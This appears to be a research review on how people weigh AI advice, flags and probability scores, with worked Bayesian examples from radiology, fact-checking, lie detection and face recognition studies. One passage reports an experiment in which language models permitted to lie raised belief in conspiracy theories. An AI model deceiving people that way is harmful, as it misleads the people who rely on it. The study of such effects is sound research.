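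The difference between attitudes and behaviour matters for warnings because a user has to respond to them. *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang and colleagues, centres on a similar distinction. It separates studies in which people only evaluated advice from studies in which they had to decide whether to follow it. People who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference for human or machine advice, but those who had to decide generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

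This may explain why Logg's participants, who had to act on the advice, still favoured algorithms when estimating things that meant little to them, such as a stranger's weight or a song's chart position. It also suggests that a survey asking staff how much they trust an AI tool's flags could overstate how readily they would follow them.

### Whether people respond, and how far they move

An average weight of advice combines how often people change their answers after seeing advice with how far they change them. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately. Participants dated paintings, identified American cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online posts and judged from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered each question by moving a slider between two options, saw advice,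 and could then move the slider again.

Half the participants saw the advice with a computer icon and half with a human one. The researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. All the advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes with a random shift.

The label changed how often people responded. For paintings, they moved the slider noticeably in 52% of cases when the advice was labelled as AI and 46% when it was labelled as human. The gap was about the same for cities and incomes, but it reversed for sarcasm, with 34% for AI and 40% for human. These differences matched participants' belief that AI was better at every task except sarcasm. In a statistical model covering all four tasks, the odds of a response rose by about 28% with each standard deviation increase in participants' belief that their own adviser was the better kind.

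When people did respond to the advice, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels in how far they moved their answers. Each task produced more than a thousand such responses, so a large difference would probably have been visible. If people move equally far under both labels, the AI label would raise the average weight of advice on paintings only as much as it raised the response rate, by about 14%. In Logg's first photograph experiment, the algorithm label raised the average weight by 50%.

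One possible reason for the gap is that Vodrahalli's participants were told the accuracy, while Logg's had only the label. If so, the machine origin of a flag with no stated accuracy may affect people more than the smaller number suggests.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Here the advice came from a real AI model that was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists responded to the advice in 30% of cases whether it was labeled as AI or human, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. The more experienced dermatologists responded less often. The sample was small, and the "human" adviser was anonymous rather than a colleague they knew and trusted.

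In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid reanalyzed the data from the four lay tasks. They plotted people's beliefs before and after the advice, separately for stronger and weaker advice, and found similar patterns under the two labels. They call this evidence suggestive. They also note a drawback of giving both labels the same advice, since a human adviser who gives exactly an AI's recommendations is not typical.

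In one experiment, people judged whether a face belonged to someone over 21, and they agreed with the AI in only 62.5% of cases. Advice adds more information when it overlaps less with a person's own judgment, so people may have good reason to give a machine more weight than a like-minded colleague. Experiments that change only whether the advice is labelled as human or machine cannot test this.

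### More weight than a person gets, or more than the advice deserves

Algorithm appreciation is a difference in how much weight people give to advice from two sources, so it does not show that either source gets too much. In another experiment, with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues compared the weights with a standard for how much weight each source should get. They described the human advice as one randomly chosen person's estimate and the algorithm's advice as based on estimates from 314 people.

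The most accurate way to use a single stranger's estimate is usually to average it with your own, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, so the right weight for it was close to 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so although they relied more on the algorithm, they also underweighted it by a much larger margin.

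Overweighting would be possible with worse advice. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best weight depends on the size of the errors:

best weight on advice = variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of adviser's errors)

An adviser who is as accurate as the participant should get a weight of 0.5, one whose typical error is twice as large should get 0.2, and one whose typical error is three times as large should get 0.1. Participants in the first photograph experiment gave the algorithm a weight of 0.45, which would have been too much if its typical error had been more than about 11% larger than their own. The weight of 0.30 given to advice labelled as human would have been too much only if the adviser's typical error had been more than about 53% larger. When advice is poor, the algorithm label could therefore lead people to overweight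 advice that they would have weighted reasonably under the human label. The advice in that experiment was almost perfect, so giving it more weight could only help.

Research on advice in general suggests that, as with the card players' signals, people adjust too little for the quality of the evidence and so give poor advisers too much weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. By the formula above, 32% is right if the adviser's typical error is about one and a half times the person's own, and too much if it is larger.

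Few comparisons of human and machine advice vary how accurate the advice is. Qin and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the kind of AI, the study design, the sample and the country, but not whether they depended on how accurate the advice was.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did vary the stated accuracy in one task, describing the same advice about paintings as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. The split between responding and moving largely held at all three levels. At 95%, people no longer responded significantly more often to more confident advice, perhaps because they already considered the source reliable. But even 65% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 if the errors are symmetrical, and in the first card experiment people had already switched from overweighting to underweighting at 1.8.

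## How far do beliefs move after an AI flag or probability?

AI warnings come either as a bare message, such as "likely error", or with a probability attached. Economists have measured how far each kind moves people's beliefs, in one experiment about the ages of strangers and another about diseases on chest X-rays. On average, people in both experiments gave the AI too little weight, but in some cases their beliefs moved much too far or in the wrong direction.

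### A bare message about a face

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports the experiment with the bare message. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people in the United States. For each face, participants used a slider to give the chance that the person was over 21. A message from an "AI Assistant" then appeared, reading either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could move the slider again. The first and second answers were equally likely to determine a bonus, so participants had a reason to take the first one seriously.

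The messages were right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, and their final answers 66% of the time. Nearly all participants would have done better by adopting the AI's answer on every face, but they left the slider where it was in 79% of cases.

A message moved participants most when it contradicted a confident view, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Participants who had put the chance at 10% or less, and then saw "More likely Over 21", went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who had started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points, and those already above 90% barely moved. The opposite message produced a similar pattern, with the most confident answers falling from 97.6% to 77.6%.

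Bayes' rule predicts a different pattern. The AI gave the message "More likely Over 21" for 82.5% of the faces that were over 21 and for 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Someone who starts at 50% should therefore rise to 73%. Someone who starts at 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39, and multiplying those by 2.75 raises the chance to only 6.6%. The model still fits poorly when the starting odds and the message are given different weights, because a chance near zero stays near zero. Even with the best-fitting weights, it predicts a rise from 2.5% to only about 10%.

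Two rules that make no use of likelihood ratios fit better:

- Under the *contraction rule*, each message brings a typical belief to mind, and people move a fixed fraction of the way towards it. For "More likely Over 21", the estimates are a typical belief of 85% and a fraction of 30%.
- Under *inertial updating*, people treat the message as setting a minimum. Those whose belief already meets it stay where they are, and the rest move a fixed fraction of the way up to it. The estimates here are a minimum of 68% and a fraction of 41%.

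For the message "More likely Over 21", these estimates give:

| Belief before | Participants' average belief after | Bayes' rule | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31.8% | 6.6% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | about 53% | 69% | 57% | 54% |
| 97% | about 97% | 99% | 93% | 97% |

In the last row, the contraction rule wrongly predicts that people become less sure after a message that agrees with them. Inertial updating avoids this error and fits the combined data best, but in a person-by-person comparison, the likelihood-ratio model fit better for about a third of participants.

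### What the same pattern would mean for a flag

If we assume the message was independent of what participants saw in the photograph, we can convert the average beliefs in the table into rough log-odds weights. Going from 2.5% to 31.8% gives a weight of 2.9, and going from 45% to 53% gives a weight of 0.3. People who were sure of the opposite therefore treated the message as about three times as strong as it was, while people who were unsure treated it as about a third as strong.

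Some of the large moves may still have been improvements, because many first answers were overconfident. The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated chance and the truth (0 or 1), so lower scores are better. The median participant's first answers scored 0.267, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Suppose that when participants said 2.5%, the person was actually over 21 a quarter of the time. The right belief after the message would then be 48%, and a participant who stopped at 31.8% would have moved too little.

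A reader of legal briefs may have no such error to correct. If 2% of references are faulty, a reader who starts at 2% is right. Suppose this reader takes a red mark to mean "more likely faulty than not", which implies a probability of at least 50%. In the simplest version of inertial updating, people move 56% of the way from their starting estimate to that minimum, so this reader would end up at 29%. The right answer for the reference checker in the earlier example is 7.5%.

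This prediction extends the results to a setting that nobody tested. Half of the faces were over 21, and the messages used the words "more likely", whereas a red mark need not imply a chance above 50%. Still, flags for rare problems might get too much weight because most cases are sound, so a flag almost always contradicts the reader's starting belief. Participants changed their beliefs most when a message contradicted them.

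### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Kovach and colleagues gave about half of the participants the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. These participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and each message came with the AI's accuracy on faces over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). Their beliefs moved in nearly the same pattern as those of participants who knew nothing about the AI.

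The information may have had little to correct, since informed participants estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average in a final survey, and uninformed ones at 67%. Participants who thought the AI more accurate moved further towards its message when it contradicted them, and those who were more confident in their own first answers moved less. Kovach and colleagues suggest that stating the accuracy could have more effect where people badly misjudge how good the system is at the start.

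*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants used advice from every source more when they were told how accurate it was, and they used the more accurate sources most. Expectations alone had less effect, since participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more.

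The two findings are compatible. An accuracy figure can make people use advice more on average without changing which cases they apply it to, and an overall accuracy of 76% does not help them decide whether to follow it for a particular face. Using the advice more helps only where people were giving it too little weight.

People who aren't told how accurate an AI is may be slow to learn it from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy after seeing it succeed or fail at tasks such as grammar and travel questions. They revised in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who initially overestimates a flagging tool's accuracy could therefore need to see many false flags before correcting that estimate.

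### Probabilities shown to radiologists

A probability contains more information than a bare message, and radiologists have more practice weighing evidence than online volunteers do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart. For each, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

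The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand and knew that the AI used only the image. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

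The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In randomly chosen pairs of patients, one with an abnormality and one without it, the AI gave the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' own would have raised this to 88%.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities cut the distance between their answers and the AI's by 18% but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

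To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used data from 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. Most of the repeated readings came from a group who waited at least two weeks between sessions, to keep memories of the earlier one from affecting the later one. The model that fitted best was:

log of final odds = 0.87 × log of odds without the AI + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

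The weight of 0.26 means the radiologists treated an AI signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 as if its ratio were 1.8. A radiologist who started at 50% would move to about 65% after seeing such a signal, whereas independent evidence of that strength warrants 91%. This is *automation neglect*, giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Some discount was appropriate because the AI and the radiologist were looking at the same image, but the AI's weight was still only 0.49 in a version of the model that fully accounted for this overlap.

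Distrust of the AI is an unlikely explanation, because only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. In a later fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) traced people's underreaction almost entirely to overconfidence in their own judgment. If overconfidence is the usual cause, telling people more about the AI's accuracy doesn't address it.

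### Counting the same shadow twice

Automation neglect cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. Someone who shifts their belief only part of the way in the right direction changes a decision only when a full shift would have changed it too, so they get less benefit from the AI but no harm. However, the radiologists did worse with the AI when its probability was in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident without it that nothing was wrong.

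The best-fitting model explains this by correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's probability as independent evidence. A small example shows how doing so can push a belief in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI, working from the same shadow, gives 30%. If the AI has extracted everything useful that the radiologist saw, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 30%.

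Taken alone, however, 30% looks like evidence for the abnormality, because it is three times the base rate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight multiplies the odds by 3.9 and ends at 72%, having counted the shadow twice. With the weights of 0.87 and 0.26, the radiologist ends at about 50%, which is still 20 points too high even though the AI gets only a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

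The experimental data show the same reversal. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it. According to the researchers' estimate of the correct beliefs, the radiologists should have given lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how correlation neglect would affect each one. Error here is the distance from the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1.

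| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the belief the right way, without going too far | 25% | −0.111 |
| Moves the belief the right way, but may go too far | 54% | +0.033 |
| Moves the belief the wrong way | 22% | +0.043 |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which explains why there was no average improvement. The researchers had not preregistered this modelling, and they used a machine-learning method to estimate the correct beliefs. But the double-counting model reproduced the harm from uncertain AI probabilities, unlike the version with automation neglect alone.

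Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a pattern similar to their own results. When the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme first reading than if their first reading was near the middle. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because "contradiction" is harder to define when the advice is a number.

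### The same weight for every case

How much weight an AI's output deserves also depends on whether the person has information that the AI lacks. Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 jackets, and the manager expects 140. The better forecast may be 140 if the manager knows about a local festival that is missing from the algorithm's data, but it may be 100 if the manager is only guessing. A manager who always splits the difference will forecast 120 in both cases, giving the algorithm too much weight in the first and too little in the second.

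In the first experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight whether or not they had valuable private information, a habit Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call *naïve advice weighting*. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

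In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

An editor using a reference checker might have private information from a library catalogue. An editor who has looked up the reference there and found every detail correct should hardly react to a flag. One who has not looked at the reference should raise the estimate by as much as the flag warrants. A list of the features behind the flag could also help editors avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the list includes the odd volume number, an editor who has already noticed it knows that the flag may add little.

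### Several AIs that agree

People can double-count evidence more easily when they consult several AI systems, because the systems' agreement looks like confirmation. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in Japan in which 260 people each made 50 predictions in one of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right on 70% of the cases.

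Three advisers gave better final accuracy than one in the income task (74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%). Five gave no further benefit. What mattered more was whether the panel agreed. These are the results for panels of three:

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: unanimous panel | Switched: split panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept: split panel |
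|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter in a panel of five also reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. Participants' accuracy still improved after a four-to-one split, but not after a three-to-two split.

The agreement should count for less the more the AIs' errors overlap. If three advisers that are each right 70% of the time make independent errors, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 12.7 and should raise a person's confidence from 50% to 93%. If they are copies of one another, it should raise that confidence only to 70%. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so the right figure was probably between the two.

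Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance. Their figures show that people gave those panels more weight, which is partly justified because advisers that agree are usually more likely to be right. A person who followed every unanimous panel would give up a correct answer whenever the panel was wrong, but might still make fewer mistakes overall. Participants did become more accurate after unanimous advice in the reoffending and dating tasks. To show that they gave the panels too much weight, the experiment would have needed their probability estimates before and after the advice and a measure of how much the advisers overlapped.

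### Too little weight and too much from the same people

People are most likely to give an AI too little weight when they are unsure and its message is informative, when the AI is confident and they have nothing to add, or when they overrate their own judgment. They are most likely to give it too much weight when a bare message contradicts a well-founded belief, when its output repeats evidence they have already used, or when they have decisive information that the AI lacks. The same person can make both errors, so people can still seriously overreact to some warnings even when the average weight is below 1.

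None of these experiments has shown people underweighting AI signals on average while overweighting the weakest ones, as they do with cards. Kovach and colleagues found weights above and below 1, but across different starting beliefs rather than different signal strengths. Their messages looked the same whether the underlying model was nearly certain or barely above 50%, so participants could not have responded to the difference.

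The radiology experiment comes closest to a direct test. Its AI signals varied in strength, and although the radiologists underweighted them overall, the uncertain ones still pushed beliefs too high. But double counting best explains this, and it can occur with strong signals as well as weak ones. A direct test would need AI signals of known and varied strength, including some with likelihood ratios close to 1, and the signals' errors would have to be independent of what participants can see for themselves.

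## When do people act on flags that are usually wrong?

A doctor who gives an AI's flag too much weight may order needless tests, and a detective who trusts a false match may arrest the wrong person. To judge whether a flag caused such a decision and whether the decision was unreasonable, we need to know how often flags of that kind are right and what people do without them. Experiments on fact-checking, medical imaging, lie detection and face recognition provide much of this information, but reports of real mistakes rarely do.

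### Fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-5.1

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model without web search. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both groups, some people saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether each headline was likely to be true.

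ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an unsure answer on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false, and giving an unsure answer on 13.

Requiring people to see ChatGPT's fact checks, rather than only the headlines, lowered their belief in the four true headlines it called false by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). It raised their belief in the two false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about by 9.1 points (1.7 to 16.4), and their willingness to share them by 9.8 points.

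The fall in belief alone doesn't show that readers gave the verdict too much weight. ChatGPT was right about 18 of the 22 headlines it called false, a precision of 82%, and its "false" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A reader who was 50% sure that a headline was true should have dropped to 18% after seeing that verdict. Even people who give a good but imperfect signal exactly the right weight will be misled when it is wrong. In a news feed where only 5% of headlines were false, however, the verdict's precision would fall to 19%.

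The unsure answers are harder to interpret. ChatGPT gave them for 13 true headlines and only two false ones, so in this set an unsure answer was fairly good evidence that a headline was true (a likelihood ratio of 6.5). Participants had no way to know that, and their belief in the 13 true headlines did not change significantly. The rise in belief in the false ones comes from an unplanned analysis of just two headlines, so it may reflect something about those two stories rather than a general tendency to believe whatever an AI doesn't reject.

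ChatGPT's fact checks also brought no clear benefit to offset the harm. DeVerna and colleagues measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's answers reduced this gap by 4.5 points, which is not a significant change, whereas fact checks written by people widened it by 18 points. The researchers collected the data on human fact checks about a year later, so the comparison is not perfect. Four wrong verdicts from ChatGPT lowered belief in true headlines, while 18 right ones did not significantly lower belief in false headlines.

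Newer fact-checkers make fewer mistakes, but people still follow them when they are wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1, which searched the web and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Each chatbot drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, and they labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after questioning the chatbot.

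| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Incorrect "False" verdicts lowered trust in true headlines at least as much as correct ones lowered trust in false headlines, so participants seem to have had little sense of which verdicts were wrong. Following the verdicts was still a good policy in this set, because at least four-fifths of the "False" verdicts were right. "Unverifiable" verdicts had no consistent effect on trust in true headlines. They lowered trust in false ones, the reverse of what DeVerna and colleagues found for unsure answers. Nobody rated the headlines twice without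 a chatbot, so some of the changes may have come from participants reconsidering their first ratings.

People are not reliably better at resisting a misleading AI than an informative one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that language models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, although later corrections reversed the increase. Unlike a flag, however, the models argued at length.

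### Marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Some older programs marked so many images that a mark was almost no evidence of cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test on past mammograms, the software marked 91% of the cases in which earlier readers had missed a cancer and 82% of the cases without cancer, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If 0.5% of women had such a cancer, about 0.6% of the marked cases would be cancers.

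Radiologists in this test recalled 16.9% of the cancer-free cases for further examination without the software and 23.9% with it. For cancers with only minimal signs, the recall rate rose from 22.3% to 30.7%. The increase was almost as large for women without cancer as for women with these faint cancers, and recalling a fifth to a quarter of the cases at random would have worked about as well. Radiologists did better on the more visible cancers, for which the position of a mark can help even when its presence does not.

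In everyday screening, radiologists were more selective. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. The software still raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found by 19.5%. Because both rose by almost the same proportion, the extra recalls were about as likely to find a cancer as those made without the software. Judged by their own standard for recalling a woman, the radiologists did not give the marks too much weight. Acting on a flag that is usually wrong can be sensible when it leads to another examination and ignoring it could mean missing a cancer.

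According to the same review, the US Food and Drug Administration requires these radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the marks. This rule may have protected their judgment.

Needless recalls often involve marked images, but this does not prove that the marks caused them. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, 83% of the needless recalls had marks from older CAD software. Newer AI software, run on the same images afterwards, marked 56% of them, although its marks could not have influenced the radiologists. Radiologists and software often flag the same harmless features. The same uncertainty about cause applies to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which found that radiologists recalled normal cases more often when the marks were larger. The larger marks may have swayed the radiologists, or may have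 covered areas that already looked odd.

Experiments with planted errors give firmer evidence of *automation bias*, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

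In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without it. The AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the arteries on ten of the scans, so at most half of the marked scans could have contained a real aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI finding that readers called unremarkable: without AI | With AI |
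|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The large fall in accuracy in the mammography study is the difference between cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones. Radiologists might have rated fewer than 80% of the mammograms correctly with no suggestion, in which case the wrong suggestions did less damage than that difference. The suggestions were also right 70% of the time even after the errors began, so they were not weak evidence.

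The aneurysm study does show what the same readers did without AI. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without it and 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did not change. Even this does not clearly show that the inexperienced readers gave the AI too much weight. If a reader cannot tell a harmless variation from an aneurysm and knows that up to half of the AI's findings are right, they have good reason to stop calling the scan unremarkable. The very experienced readers probably had better evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

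### Accusing someone of lying

A flag may lead people to do things they would otherwise avoid, such as calling someone a liar. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They trained an algorithm on the statements, then had 2,040 other people each judge one statement. A correct judgment earned £0.50. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation would cost the writer money.

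The algorithm flagged 81% of the lies and 47% of the true statements, so its flags were right 63% of the time and had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The researchers told judges that it did better than people on average, but did not tell them how reliable its flags were.

Some judges had no algorithm, and others saw its verdict automatically. The rest could request the verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. The researchers randomly refused half of these requests, which shows how often people who wanted the verdict would have accused someone without it.

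| Judges | Accusations after a "lie" verdict | After a "true" verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | | | 19% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 40% | 13% | 30% |
| Asked for the verdict and received it | 85% | 6% | 58% |
| Asked for the verdict but did not receive it | | | 28% |

The flag changed what people did. Judges who asked for the verdict and got it made twice as many accusations as those who asked but by chance did not get it. They also followed "lie" verdicts twice as often as judges who saw them automatically, perhaps because people who ask for an algorithm's opinion already intend to use it.

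These results don't show that the judges overrated the algorithm. To earn as much as possible, a judge should have accused the writer after every "lie" verdict, since 63% of those verdicts were right. By that standard, the judges who were shown the verdicts automatically didn't follow them often enough. They may have doubted the algorithm, or they may have believed it but not wanted to take money from a stranger. The experiment recorded accusations, not beliefs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

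Lies may be much rarer in real life than in this experiment. Von Schenk and colleagues mention that schools already use algorithms to find academic dishonesty. Suppose a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot, using a detector with the same error rates as the one in the experiment. It would flag 81 of the chatbot's essays and 424 that students had written themselves, so only 16% of its flags would be right. If teachers accused the student after 85% of flags, they would accuse about 360 honest students. A real detector could have a much lower false alarm rate, and teachers who knew that cheating was rare might accuse fewer students.

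The school's procedures could matter as much as the teachers' beliefs. A teacher who pastes a suspicious essay into a detector resembles the judges who asked for a verdict, and may be inclined to follow the detector's result, while one whose software checks every essay is more like the judges who saw verdicts automatically. If the school sends every flagged essay to a misconduct hearing, even a teacher who thinks the flag is probably wrong has no say in whether the student is accused.

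### Face recognition on the street

Police use face recognition in two ways. Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers decide within moments whether to stop someone. After a crime, investigators can compare a picture of the culprit with a large database, and the software returns the most similar faces.

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials of live facial recognition cameras. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts because they did not believe the faces matched. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 confirmed eight alerts and disproved 14. At least 19% of all the alerts were right, as were 36% of those that officers checked. Without the system, the officers would presumably have had no reason to stop most of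 these people.

The officers dismissed more than a third of the system's alerts, so they did not simply obey it. But Fussey and Murray criticise inconsistent decisions and a "presumption to intervene". An officer with that presumption might stop someone who is probably innocent, so we cannot tell from the number of stops how strongly individual officers believed the alerts. A brief identity check may also be reasonable when there is a one-in-three chance that the person is on the watchlist, but an arrest on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

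The Metropolitan Police's more recent figures are very different. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force's facial recognition cameras scanned over three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and that police arrested 962 people after these deployments. The force counted 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If every arrest came from a correct alert, about 99% of the alerts were right. These are the force's own figures, but they include false alerts that led to no action, which most field evidence omits.

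### Face recognition after a crime

Database searches are riskier because the software looks for people who resemble the culprit, and an innocent person may be a very close match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether a confidence score can distort the comparison that follows. The 149 participants compared a robber's face with three candidates whom a program had supposedly found. The researchers assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates at random, so the scores had a likelihood ratio of 1.

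The scores changed how similar the faces looked. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' similarity ratings averaged 4.21 for whichever candidate had the score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom participants identified as the robber. Among the 110 people who chose a candidate, about a third chose each one. All three candidates were presumably innocent, so 74% of participants identified an innocent person. The experiment had no group that saw the faces without any mention of face recognition, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the program caused.

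A criminal record influenced participants more than the information in the first task did. In a second task, the researchers picked one candidate at random and described that person as having committed similar crimes. Of the participants who chose a candidate, 51% chose that one, while 26% and 23% chose the other two. The first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, so the type of information may not be the only reason for the difference.

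Professionals can be susceptible too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before showing them to examiners. The examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top of the list, whether or not it was the right one.

Simple labels can also affect how people compare two faces. In three experiments, Fysh and Bindemann (2018, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*) found that people judged pairs less accurately when an onscreen label was wrong. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*) used the real verdicts of a system that was right about every pair. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants who saw just the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and were overconfident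 about difficult pairs. No participant was as accurate as the system, so all of them must have rejected some correct verdicts.

### Wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match. Both are from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group that has represented some of the victims. Some of the matches were easy to doubt. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

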